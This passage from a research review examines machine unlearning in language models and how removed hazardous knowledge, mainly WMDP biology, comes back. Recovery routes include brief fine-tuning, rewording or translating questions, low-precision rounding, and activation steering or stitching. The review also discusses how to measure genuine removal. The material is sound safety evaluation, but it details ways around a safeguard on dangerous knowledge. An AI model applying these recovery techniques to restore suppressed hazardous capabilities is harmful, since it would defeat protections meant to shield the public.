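When Che and colleagues applied RMU to Llama 3 8B, they trained only layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32. The other 29 layers kept whatever they had learned about biology, but the later ones received a useless signal when the text was about the kind of biology RMU was meant to remove.

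### Eight methods and eleven attacks

To compare unlearning methods, Che and colleagues trained each model on up to 1,600 passages from biology papers as the forget set and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages as the retain set. They tested gradient difference, RMU and six other methods. ELM trains the model to imitate one that does not know the subject. Representation rerouting (RR) pushes activations on forget-set text to be at right angles to their original direction, and RepNoise makes them resemble random noise. PB&J filters out the activation patterns that matter most for the forget set. RMU+LAT adds to RMU an adversary that disturbs the activations during training, and TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

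The table gives the best version of each method. The original model scored 70% on the biology part of WMDP and 0.78 out of 1 for longer written answers. The recovery share compares the model's score after the best attack on activations or weights with that 70%.

| Method | WMDP biology after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on activations or weights | Recovery share | Written answers |
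|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 | 0.78 |

RMU lowered the model's score by 44 percentage points, and the best attack restored 31 of them, or about 70%. ELM lowered the score by 46 points and attack restored 47, so all of the measured knowledge returned. The same kinds of attack raised the original model's score by only one point, so these gains are not just a general effect of the attacks.

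TAR looks like the exception. The best attack on it recovered 8 of 42 points (about 19%), but its score for written answers had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12. A model that can barely write a paragraph is no use to its owner, and TAR's resistance might be a side effect of the damage. This objection applies less to RMU, which kept most of its fluency. Attacks also recovered less from RMU than from the other usable methods.

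Che and colleagues ranked the methods by an unlearning score. They subtracted the drop in general usefulness from the drop in WMDP accuracy, then divided by the drop that would have brought WMDP accuracy down to chance. A perfect method would score 1. TAR lost 0.42 on WMDP and 0.38 in usefulness, so it scored (0.42 − 0.38)/0.45, or 0.09. RR came first with 0.96 and ELM second with 0.95, yet attackers could recover nearly everything from both. The score measures how a model behaves before anyone tampers with it, so a developer choosing by it would have picked two of the easiest methods to reverse.

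The fine-tuning attacks also took little compute. The longest updated the weights 50 times, while one automated search for attack prompts ran the model at least 5,120 times. Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reverse state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps. They say all their fine-tuning stayed within that limit and used at most 128 examples, but their appendix also lists attacks of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples, so some of the highest scores in the table may have taken more than 16 steps. Their strongest evidence is that a single step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

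### Removing a programming language

A skill may respond differently to unlearning than the facts that WMDP tests. In November 2026, Proud and Fram reported attempts to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to write Perl, a programming language, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. They gave the model 33 Perl problems, with four tries at each, and ran the programs to see if they worked. They accepted an edit only if it lowered the success rate in Python and Bash by less than 10 percentage points and left ordinary text prediction almost unchanged.

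Their version of RMU could edit one layer or many. It scaled the activations to each layer's usual size, and its retain term covered both neighbouring skills and general text. In one run that edited all 36 layers, the share of problems the model solved fell slowly from 94% to 45.5% by step 367, then dropped to 11.4% by step 373.

Such a sudden drop makes it hard to stop at the right moment. Proud and Fram tried to do so in five new all-layer runs, but in three, Bash deteriorated too much before Perl reached the target. They then added Bash to the retain set for five more runs, and all five still damaged Bash first. RepNoise was even more abrupt. In each of eight runs, working Perl dropped sharply within a single step, and later versions of the model had lost 20 to 25 points in Bash.

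The probability that the model gave to correct programs was a poor guide to when to stop unlearning. When this probability had fallen by about the same amount, the models trained with RepNoise had lost more than half of their Perl performance, while those trained with NPO had lost only 8% to 15%. Probabilities are much quicker to compute than test results, but a developer who monitored only probabilities could easily believe that the model had lost a skill when it could still write working programs.

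In all five runs that edited only layer 6, Proud and Fram could pick a saved version that met the Perl target without breaking the limits on other skills. When they edited more layers, they could do this in at most two runs out of five. The number of layers may not explain the difference, because the runs also differed in which layers they edited and in the total strength of the edit.

Even these clean results were modest. The target was to remove about half of the original Perl performance, or 56% with a safety margin, so a successfully edited model could still solve about four problems in ten. After fine-tuning on eight examples, all five models regained at least half of the performance they had lost.

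The kind of failure also differed. In pilot runs, the model with one edited layer wrote programs that were recognizably Perl but did not work. With all 36 layers edited, it soon produced truncated or empty answers. Such answers lower a Perl score even if the model still knows Perl, so they are little evidence that it has lost the skill.

### Unlearning lost in rounding

Some unlearning is lost to rounding before anyone attacks the model. Training usually stores each weight with 32 bits, while the released model uses 16, often in a format called bf16. Near a weight of 0.0123, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart. If unlearning has moved the weight by less than half that distance, rounding returns it to its original value.

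Proud and Fram compared models in training with their saved 16-bit copies in early Perl experiments with SimNPO and a method like gradient difference. The probability of correct programs fell 2.3 to 7.2 times as much in the models in training as in the saved copies. Each method had only one run, and the 16-bit models also did their arithmetic at lower precision, so rounding of the weights may not explain the whole difference. But a developer who tests the model in training and releases the saved copy could overestimate how much the released model has forgotten.

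Rounding can also undo an attack. The gentlest fine-tuning of a model with Perl removed used eight examples and a very low learning rate, and rounding the result to 16 bits erased 82% of the recovery. At learning rates ten or more times higher, nearly all of the recovery survived. An attacker can choose a higher learning rate, so rounding offers no protection.

### LOCUS

If unlearning fails because it changes the model too broadly or in the wrong places, finding the knowledge first might help. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) presents LOCUS, which does this in three stages.

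It begins with pairs of prompts on the same topic, one hazardous and one harmless. For each part of the network, the researchers replace the activations from the hazardous prompt with those from the harmless one. If the model then becomes less sure of the right answer, that part contributes to the knowledge. They also make the reverse swap and select the parts with the largest effects.

Next, they find the directions in which the activations of the paired prompts differ most, and remove any component that general abilities also use. If the columns of $Q$ are the directions that remain, each selected weight matrix $W$ becomes

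$$W' = W\,(I - \lambda\, Q Q^{\top}),$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves its input unchanged. With $\lambda = 1$, the edited matrix ignores everything in its input that lies along those directions, and a smaller $\lambda$ only weakens it. The last stage is a short round of training to forget, limited to about 1% of the weights in the selected parts. It avoids changes that the researchers estimate would hurt general performance.

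On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered the WMDP biology score from 64.8% to 37.8% and MMLU from 67.4% to 64.9%. The edit was selective, since cybersecurity and chemistry scores fell by less than one point. Random guessing would score 25% on the biology test, so the model still kept about a third of its original margin above chance.

Das and Roy then fine-tuned the models on 100 other WMDP biology questions with LoRA. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B, converted into recovery shares.

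| Method | Biology score after unlearning | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the forget-set loss across the whole model | 38.9% | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Gradient difference | 40.7% | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Editing activations | 42.3% | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

LOCUS slows recovery. After 100 steps, a model treated with LOCUS had recovered about as much as one treated with gradient difference had after 25. But its score had reached 58.4% and was still rising when the test ended, and results on two smaller models were similar. Das and Roy claim only greater resistance to recovery, not permanent deletion.

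A factor of four is also little extra work for an attacker whose whole fine-tuning run is 100 steps. The test used one learning rate and one size of LoRA correction, and an attacker could try others. Outside researchers would need to repeat the test before anyone relied on the figure.

Locating knowledge before removing it may also matter less than the LOCUS results suggest. Proud and Fram tested four other methods that do this, and none clearly beat edits made without trying to locate anything. One of them, PISCES, edits internal features associated with a concept, such as Harry Potter. Models edited this way resisted recovery better than models treated with RMU, but so did several models that had the same edit applied to randomly chosen features. The resistance may therefore have come from the type of edit rather than its location. Das and Roy showed that small edits caused more forgetting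 in the parts of the network they chose than in random parts. However, their fine-tuning tests compared LOCUS only with other methods, so the type of edit could also explain why knowledge returned more slowly after LOCUS.

### A shared inhibitor

Eight examples can restore half of a lost programming skill, even though they are too few to teach a model much Perl. The leading explanation is that unlearning leaves most of the knowledge intact and adds something that suppresses it, which Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call an inhibitor in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*. They propose that ordinary unlearning creates one inhibitor for the whole forget set, so fine-tuning on any part of that set switches the inhibitor off and restores the rest of the knowledge too.

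They tested the idea by trying to build several inhibitors instead of one. Their method, layered unlearning, divides the forget set into parts $F_1, \dots, F_k$ and unlearns them in stages. At stage $i$,

$$\theta_i = U\big(\theta_{i-1},\; F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_i,\; R \cup F_{i+1} \cup \dots \cup F_k\big),$$

where $U$ is any ordinary unlearning method, followed by the weights it starts from, the data to forget and the data to retain. With three parts, A, B and C, the model first has to forget A while it still answers questions on B and C. It then forgets A and B while keeping C, and finally all three.

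Forgetting A alone should require an inhibitor that affects only A. Later fine-tuning on C should switch off the last stage's inhibitor, which covers everything, but not the one that covers only A. Fine-tuning on A should switch off all of them. The account therefore predicts a one-way barrier, where training on A brings back C but training on C does not bring back A.

Qian and colleagues divided the WMDP questions into random subsets and applied RMU to Zephyr 7B, an open-weight model from 2023. After ordinary RMU, fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions from subset C raised accuracy on subset A to 43%. After layered RMU, accuracy on A reached only 26%, about the level of guessing. Layering gave no barrier in the other direction, where fine-tuning on A raised accuracy on C to 45% after ordinary RMU and 50% after layered RMU. With SimNPO, layering gave a weaker barrier that worked in both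 directions.

The pattern also appeared in a tiny classifier trained to distinguish clusters of points from a background. After it unlearned two groups of clusters, A and B, at the same time, retraining it on B raised its accuracy on A from 2% to 93%. After layered unlearning, the same retraining raised accuracy on A to only 30%.

The barrier was weaker when Qian and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary text about the subject instead of questions. Training on text from C raised accuracy on A to 36% after layered RMU, compared with 50% after ordinary RMU. With text from B, the difference almost disappeared, at 44% compared with 48%. If the separate inhibitors exist, ordinary text switches off more of them than questions do.

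The results fit the inhibitor account, but the evidence is behavioural, and nobody has located the inhibitor in Zephyr's weights. The researchers came closer in a toy language model with 4,288 parameters. When they moved parts of the layered model into the ordinary one, most of the resistance transferred with the attention components.

Some of the recovery could also come simply from shared weights, without a separate mechanism that suppresses the subject. In the classifier, the same weights handle neighbouring points, so repairing them for one group also repairs them for the other. Retraining on one group restored the other much less when the two groups lay far apart. Virology questions presumably share a lot of weights as well, which could explain why recovery is broad.

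Other findings are easier to explain if the knowledge survives unlearning. Proud and Fram used RMU at layer 27 of two Qwen3 models to remove geography facts. The edited models ranked the correct completion first for only 47% to 60% of the facts. But when asked whether each candidate answer was correct, they gave the true answer the highest probability of "yes" for every fact. Proud and Fram also cite a 2024 study in which removing a single direction restored benchmark accuracy after RMU, much as removing the refusal direction stops refusals.

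### Where the model changes

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, studied five languages and found that unlearning changed the last layers most, where the model turns what it knows into words. One might expect this pattern if unlearning only suppresses answers. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B facts from TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors whom no model could have seen in pretraining. They then made each model forget two of these authors, mainly by training it to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer.

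They could then compare each model's activations before and after unlearning, layer by layer. For the same question, Qwen's activations stayed closely aligned through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the late layers.

The researchers also tried to reverse the suppression without training. They copied the model that still knew all the authors and made the copy forget some authors other than the two of interest. The average difference between these two models' activations was a direction for "having unlearned" that contained nothing about the two authors of interest. Subtracting this direction from the original unlearned model's activations recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random directions recovered much less. A direction computed from English questions also worked in the other four languages, most strongly in Chinese.

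This is among the best evidence that the facts were still there, since neither the questions nor the answers about the forgotten authors were used to compute the direction. It is less impressive as an attack because it needs a copy of the model from before unlearning, and anyone with that copy could ask it for the facts. Xiang and colleagues also tuned the intervention's strength on the forgotten questions to estimate the worst case.

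They also found an easier way around unlearning, which is to ask in another language. A model that had learned the facts in German answered 90% of the German questions correctly. Unlearning in German lowered that score by 86 percentage points, unlearning in English by 41, and unlearning in Turkish by 8. A developer who runs unlearning only in English may leave much of the knowledge available in other languages.

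The late-layer finding does not apply to every method. RMU is designed to change activations early, at layer 7 in the Llama experiment, while LOCUS changes them most about 60% of the way through the network. Even in the multilingual study, a different analysis distinguished activations for Chinese questions before unlearning from those after it as early as layer 10. The models had also learned about the invented authors in a brief round of fine-tuning. Knowledge from pretraining may be spread through the network differently and respond differently to unlearning.

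Das and Roy offer the best evidence that unlearning can affect a model's internal activations as well as its output. They trained simple probes to read the correct WMDP biology answers from Qwen3-8B's activations. In the original model, the probes were right more than 76% of the time in the late layers. After unlearning by raising the loss or by editing activations, the probes were still right 67% to 68% of the time in the middle layers, although the models themselves scored around 40%, a gap that the inhibitor account predicts. After unlearning with LOCUS, the probes' accuracy fell to about 31.5% over roughly the middle half of the network, not far above chance.

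Yet the same model recovered to 58.4% after 100 steps of fine-tuning. The knowledge may still have been in the weights but no longer showed up in the activations in a form that a simple probe could read. Or the 100 practice questions may have taught the model some of it again, in which case LOCUS erased more than its recovery share suggests.

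## How can recovery be told apart from learning afresh?

A model that regains a lost ability after fine-tuning may have kept it in its weights or learned it again from the new data. The fine-tuning test of LOCUS can't distinguish between these explanations, because some of the 100 practice questions may rely on the same facts as the test questions.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define complete removal using facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the fact if

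$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The right answer is 1948. If it had been 1949, training would have produced different weights, but after perfect unlearning the difference would be gone, apart from random variation.

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model, so researchers try to extract the fact instead. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that no procedure using only the unlearned weights can increase the information they contain about $Y$. If such a procedure produces the right answers more often than guessing would, the weights still contained them. The evidence gets weaker as a test uses more outside information, such as training data or another model's activations.

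### Changing the question or the precision

Asking a question in another form teaches the model nothing. For example, Proud and Fram used yes-or-no questions to recover every true geography answer after RMU at layer 27. These facts were therefore still in the weights, even though all 24 RMU versions in that experiment damaged other abilities too much, by the researchers' limits, for the model to be usable.

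*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that rewording a question, or putting five worked examples before it, could raise accuracy more than tenfold after unlearning. Accuracy can rise more than tenfold only if it starts below 10%, and random guessing on a four-option test averages 25%. On such a test, part of the gain could come from the model giving valid answers again, whether or not it knows the right ones.

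Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, recovered answers by telling the unlearned model which words in the question to focus on. Asked what pay rise health workers in Scotland had accepted in 2023, the original model answered 6.5% and the unlearned one answered 7%. To choose the words, the researchers deleted each word of the question in turn and measured how much less likely the original model became to give its answer. They then added a sentence such as "Focus on … to answer" to the question. Averaged over six unlearning methods, this recovered 51% of answers about news articles and 31% about the Harry Potter books, compared with 34% and 15% for an alternative method.

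The added sentence only repeats words from the question, but choosing those words depends on a model that knows the answer. Zhang and colleagues also tried different combinations of words for each question, which makes a correct answer by luck more likely. Their results are therefore good evidence that much of the knowledge survived, but they probably overstate how much someone without the original model could recover.

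Changing the precision of the weights also adds no knowledge. Proud and Fram cite a 2025 study in which rounding an unlearned model's weights to 4 bits restored information that the model had apparently lost. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so a weight that unlearning has moved slightly will often round to the same value as the original. People commonly round models this way to run them on cheaper hardware, so a user could reverse some unlearning by accident.

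Rounding can also hide a recovery. The effect of the gentlest fine-tuning of the Perl models nearly vanished in 16-bit weights, and in a similar check on Harry Potter facts, 90% of the recovery disappeared. But the number of weights that return to their old values isn't a reliable measure of how much the behaviour has changed. When Proud and Fram merged refusal-removing corrections into another model, rounding erased 37% to 41% of the individual weight changes, yet the model complied with at most 8 fewer of 200 harmful requests, and in some cases it complied with more. Testers therefore need to run the model at the precision that its users or attackers will use.

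### Ten texts from the retain set

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on data as unrelated as possible to the lost knowledge. Zephyr 7B scored 64.4% on WMDP biology before unlearning and 29.9% after unlearning with RMU. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set raised the score to 61.6%, and a thousand examples restored it completely.

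Łucki and colleagues call the retain set for biology "unrelated", which is somewhat too strong because the set covers general biology. But the model's score rose by about 32 percentage points on a test of 1,273 questions, or roughly 400 more correct answers. It could hardly have learned all of those from ten texts on other parts of biology. Doshi and Stickland likewise found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance.

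Łucki and colleagues compared RMU and NPO with a version of the model they had trained to refuse questions on the same subjects. The table gives their results as recovery shares.

| Test | What it brings in | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting 0.9% to 2.4% of the weights | A choice of weights, based on the forget set and MMLU | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Adding a string before every question | A search using six WMDP questions | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
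| Suppressing one direction at each layer | A comparison with the original model's activations | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | Text on neighbouring subjects | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | Text on the forgotten subject | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.81 |

RMU was easier to reverse than refusal training in all of these tests, although it is meant to remove knowledge that refusal training leaves in place. NPO was harder to reverse than either, but it lowered MMLU from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it by only one point.

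RMU had passed a different test, in which the researchers tried to read the answers from the activations after each layer. The best layer gave only 31.8%. But the full score came back without any change to the weights, so the knowledge must have been in the weights even though this method couldn't find it in the activations.

### Sentence structure and topic

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) challenges the finding that text closer to a forgotten subject is better at restoring it. In a benchmark called BLUR, text about Harry Potter restored more forgotten Harry Potter facts than text about wizards in general, which restored more than meaningless filler. But the sets differed in size, so a single pass through the larger ones gave the model more updates. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave every set the same number of updates and took the best result during training,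 most of the advantage of the closer topics disappeared. On Harry Potter, even the "Lorem ipsum" filler did about as well as the rest.

Yoon and colleagues then separated topic from sentence structure using the invented authors of TOFU. They made a model forget ten authors and tested whether it could recover their full names from questions that gave, for example, an author's place and date of birth. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors. To measure how similar two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ are on the surface, they used

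$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. "Cat" and "cut" differ by one change in three letters, so they score 0.67. The questions about other authors' names scored 0.45 on average against the test questions, while those on the same authors scored 0.23.

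The similar sentences were more effective with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of raising the loss on the forgotten authors, further training on questions about those same authors restored none of the names, but training on the names of other authors restored some of the forgotten names within a few updates.

This is strong evidence against fresh learning, because the more effective set contained nothing about the authors in the test. The less effective set contained their names, and one of its answers, that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, nearly answers a test question asking for the author born there on a certain date. The unlearning seems to have suppressed a way of answering a certain form of question, and training on that form with other names weakened the suppression. Yoon and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the forget set into varied sentences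 before unlearning made recovery harder.

Testers should therefore fine-tune on text that covers different topics but has the same form as the forgotten material. If they use only text with a very different structure, they may see no recovery and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger found a way to retrain a model on the forgotten subject without giving away the test answers. They chose facts that could not be worked out from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events, and made the model unlearn all of them. They then split the facts into a training part, $T$, and a test part, $V$, retrained the model on $T$, and measured its accuracy on $V$. Since the model can't work out the facts in $V$ from those in $T$, a rise in accuracy on $V$ probably means that retraining has undone a suppression that covered both parts.

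They used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts:

- dates of major events in the 20th century
- MMLU questions, grouped so that the training and test subjects had little in common
- WMDP questions, after removing those that shared information or tested skills
- birthdays of invented people, which they first had to teach the model

In each case, the researchers retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They used ordinary sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that the results would not depend on a single format. For unlearning, they tried RMU, gradient difference, and training on incorrect answers, setting the strength of each so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

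For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This figure is a ratio of accuracies, not a recovery share, which is the fraction of lost accuracy regained. For example, if the original model scores 80%, the unlearned one scores 30%, and retraining brings it back to 70%, the ratio is about 88%, but the recovery share is 0.80 because the model has regained 40 of the 50 lost points. A model that guessed at random would score 25%, which is 31% of the original's accuracy by Deeb and Roger's measure. Even allowing for that, the unlearned models regained most of the lost accuracy.

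The unlearned historical dates came back after retraining even when the researchers made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%. The need to protect other knowledge therefore doesn't fully explain why the unlearning methods failed.

For the invented birthdays, models unlearned with gradient difference or training on wrong answers recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, little more than guessing would give. The recovery rate after RMU was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove. If so, tests on invented facts, including TOFU's fictional author profiles, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for virology. But Deeb and Roger tested only one set of invented facts.

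Testing whether retraining on some facts restores others doesn't work for every kind of ability. The facts must be independent of one another, and a skill such as programming is hard to divide into independent parts. The test could also miss surviving knowledge. If unlearning had suppressed each fact separately, in a different place, retraining on some facts might not restore the others.

### Controls

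A recovery test can go wrong if the training teaches the model the answers, or if the attack is too weak to bring back knowledge that is still there, so researchers need controls for both.

To rule out teaching, researchers can give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger trained Llama 3 8B on some of the invented birthdays without first teaching it any of them, and its best score on the others was 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. The difference may be due to chance, since they tried several learning rates and reported the best result, and it is far too small to explain the recoveries on the other sets. For a subject like virology, a model pretrained on filtered data could serve as the control.

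Fine-tuning may also repair general damage that unlearning did to a model. In one test on versions of Llama 3 8B, training on maths word problems raised the WMDP biology score from 26.4% to 54.1% after unlearning with gradient difference. But MMLU also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%, so the model had probably regained the ability to answer multiple-choice questions of any kind. After unlearning with RMU, the same training raised the biology score from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original 73.2%, while MMLU fell slightly, so that gain is much more likely to be recovered biology knowledge.

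A failed recovery needs at least as much checking as a successful one, because the unlearning may have damaged the model so badly that it can't learn anything. The failure would then be little evidence of whether the forgotten knowledge remains. Proud and Fram checked for such damage in the models edited with PISCES, which had resisted their attacks. When they tried to teach these models eight invented facts, the models learned five, while the unedited model learned six. The edit had therefore not destroyed the ability to learn, though their control with randomly chosen features still left the benefit of PISCES in doubt.

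Testers also need to know that their attack works. Proud and Fram used another method to locate and delete facts about film directors in Qwen3-1.7B, and planned to attack the edited model. But when they tried their attacks on a model edited with ordinary RMU, the attacks recovered less than half of what RMU had removed. They skipped the planned test because a failed attack would not have shown whether the facts were gone.

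Researchers can check more directly by hiding the knowledge themselves, as they did with password-locked models to test elicitation. Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it forget some of them by changing only the second half. The layers that had learned the birthdays did not change during the forgetting, so the information must still have been there. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and was 82% on those the model was supposed to keep. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. This worked even though the model had learned to suppress particular people's birthdays, which should be harder to undo than suppression of birthdays in general. The case is artificial, though, and real unlearning may hide knowledge differently.

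### Tests that contain the answer

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, restored unlearned knowledge with activation stitching, a test that requires no training. They gave the same question to the original model and its unlearned version. At a chosen layer, they replaced the unlearned model's activations with the original's, and the unlearned model's remaining layers finished the computation.

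Researchers replaced activations in three unlearned versions of Zephyr 7B and tested them on 100 WMDP biology questions. RMU had changed only layers 6 to 8 of its model. Replacing the activations at layer 6 restored the original accuracy, even though the edited layers 7 and 8 still ran afterwards. The model unlearned with ELM recovered more gradually, and the one unlearned with SimNPO reached the original accuracy when activations were replaced at layers 11 to 13. MMLU scores stayed almost unchanged.

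Correct answers after the swap may come from the original model rather than the unlearned one. If researchers made the swap after the last layer, the combined model would be the original, and it would pass the test even if unlearning had removed all biology knowledge from the other model. At an earlier layer, the original's activations may already contain much of what the answer requires. Sharma and Trivedi acknowledge this problem. When they used a direction computed from the unlearned model alone, they recovered only part of the lost accuracy, but that partial recovery is better evidence of what the unlearned model retained.

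The experiment does show that the later layers can still use the original model's activations. The size of the change in activations doesn't explain the effect on its own. In a related experiment on refusals, replacing the activations of Llama 2 7B's chat model with those of its base version cut refusals to 28%. Random noise as large as the difference between the two models' activations left refusals at 98%. Adding the average difference between the models also had little effect, so the drop in refusals depended on the base model's activations for each particular request.

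Activation stitching supplies new activations for every question, so it can bring in a new answer each time. Łucki and colleagues' test instead suppressed one direction at each layer, and these directions were the same for every question. They found the directions by comparing the unlearned model with the original, but a few dozen fixed directions could hardly encode the answers to hundreds of questions.

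Proud and Fram measured how much recall a donor model can supply. In a small model with 67 million parameters, they reset the numbers that represent 140 tokens, mostly names, and recall of facts about them fell to 6%. Replacing these numbers with ones from a donor, a separately trained copy of the model, raised recall to 77%. Donor numbers also raised recall from 3% to 60% in a reference model whose training had left out those names, so most of the apparent recovery could have come from the donor rather than from facts that had survived elsewhere in the edited model.

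### How much the model had to learn

Researchers can measure how much new learning took place instead of trying to exclude it. If a model already has an ability, fine-tuning should need to supply very little information to bring it out.

One approach limits how many parameters training can change. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95% of the gap. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 400 bytes. That is too little to store much knowledge of a subject, so the rest of the model must already have contained most of what the task required.

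Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information directly. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with identical copies of a model. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the model gives an answer probability $p$, sending it takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so more likely answers need fewer bits. After each answer, both people train their copies on it in the same way, and the model gets better at predicting the next one.

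Excess description length (EDL) is the total cost of sending the answers this way, minus what the same number of new answers would cost with the fully trained model:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the number of bits needed to encode answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ before the model has trained on it, $\theta^*$ is the final weights, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average number of bits the final model needs per answer on new questions. The difference is the information that the model has learned from the data and can use on other questions. If the answers are coin flips, each takes one bit to encode both before and after training, so the EDL is zero however much the model has trained.

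An example shows how this separates eliciting an ability from teaching it. Suppose two models both score 50% on 100 yes-or-no questions about unrelated facts. Model A has all 100 answers in its weights, but is equally likely to answer truthfully or give the opposite answer. Model B has none of the answers and guesses. Both then train on questions drawn at random, with repeats, and remember each answer after seeing it once.

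For model A, the first answer takes one bit and determines which way to respond. Later answers take no bits, so the EDL stays at one bit no matter how long training goes on. Model B needs one bit for every fact it hasn't seen before. After 100 draws, it will have seen 63.4 different facts on average, which takes 63.4 bits. It still has to guess on the other 36.6% of questions, so 100 new answers would take 36.6 bits. Its EDL is the difference, about 27 bits.

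| Training examples | EDL of model A | Per example | EDL of model B | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.10 | 0.5 bits | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.01 | 27 bits | 0.27 |
| 180 | 1 bit | 0.006 | 54 bits | 0.30 |
| 500 | 1 bit | 0.002 | 96 bits | 0.19 |

After 500 examples, both models answer nearly everything correctly, but model B has had to absorb almost 100 times as much information. Total EDL doesn't help tell them apart after only ten examples, because model B has learned too little for its EDL to be large. The trend in EDL per example is more informative, since it falls from the start for model A but rises for model B until that model has covered most of the facts.

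*Bits That Count* (Donoway and colleagues, 2026) reports the same patterns in real language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. When the researchers taught a model a skill such as multiplication in advance, the information it needed for a later task that used the skill fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is good evidence that EDL responds to what a model already knows, because the researchers controlled that knowledge. They also found that a few bits from a single example could often unlock much of a model's best performance.

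### Doubts about the measures

EDL depends on how the model trains as well as on what it knows. A different learning rate can give a different value for the same model and data, so comparisons require the same training procedure. This could be a serious problem for unlearned models, because if a developer had made a model slow to fine-tune without removing any knowledge, it might need many examples to recover and so look as if it were learning from nothing. *Bits That Count* lists tasks in arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and complex reasoning, none of which is a subject that a model has unlearned.

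Learning the format of an answer can also distort the result. A model may need several examples to learn that answers should begin with a certain phrase, and this adds to the EDL even if the model already knows the subject. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the part of the output that contains the answer. They also stress that EDL measures how well a model predicts answers, which the model might do by exploiting patterns in the questions without knowing much about the subject.

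Most of the recovery results have a similar weakness because they rely on multiple-choice scores. Łucki and colleagues found strings that made RMU models write normal sentences again when asked WMDP questions, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. The strings that restored the most multiple-choice accuracy did not necessarily restore the ability to hold a conversation.

A small check of written answers found the same problem in two versions of Llama 3 8B, one unlearned with RMU and the other with a variant of it. Suppressing a direction in their activations had raised their WMDP biology scores from 28% to 54% and from 34% to 58%. But when the models explained the answers that had changed, only 40% of the recovered answers from the first model and 47% from the second looked genuine, with reasoning that supported the chosen option. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the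 choice, didn't support it or made no sense.

As a baseline for these percentages, 63% and 60% of the explanations supported the answer on questions that the same models had answered correctly both before and after the intervention. Much of the incoherence therefore came from damage that unlearning had already done to the models' writing. Someone who wanted to use the recovered knowledge would also have to repair that damage, and multiple-choice scores don't measure how much more training this would take.

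## Can a model's weights be made to resist recovery?

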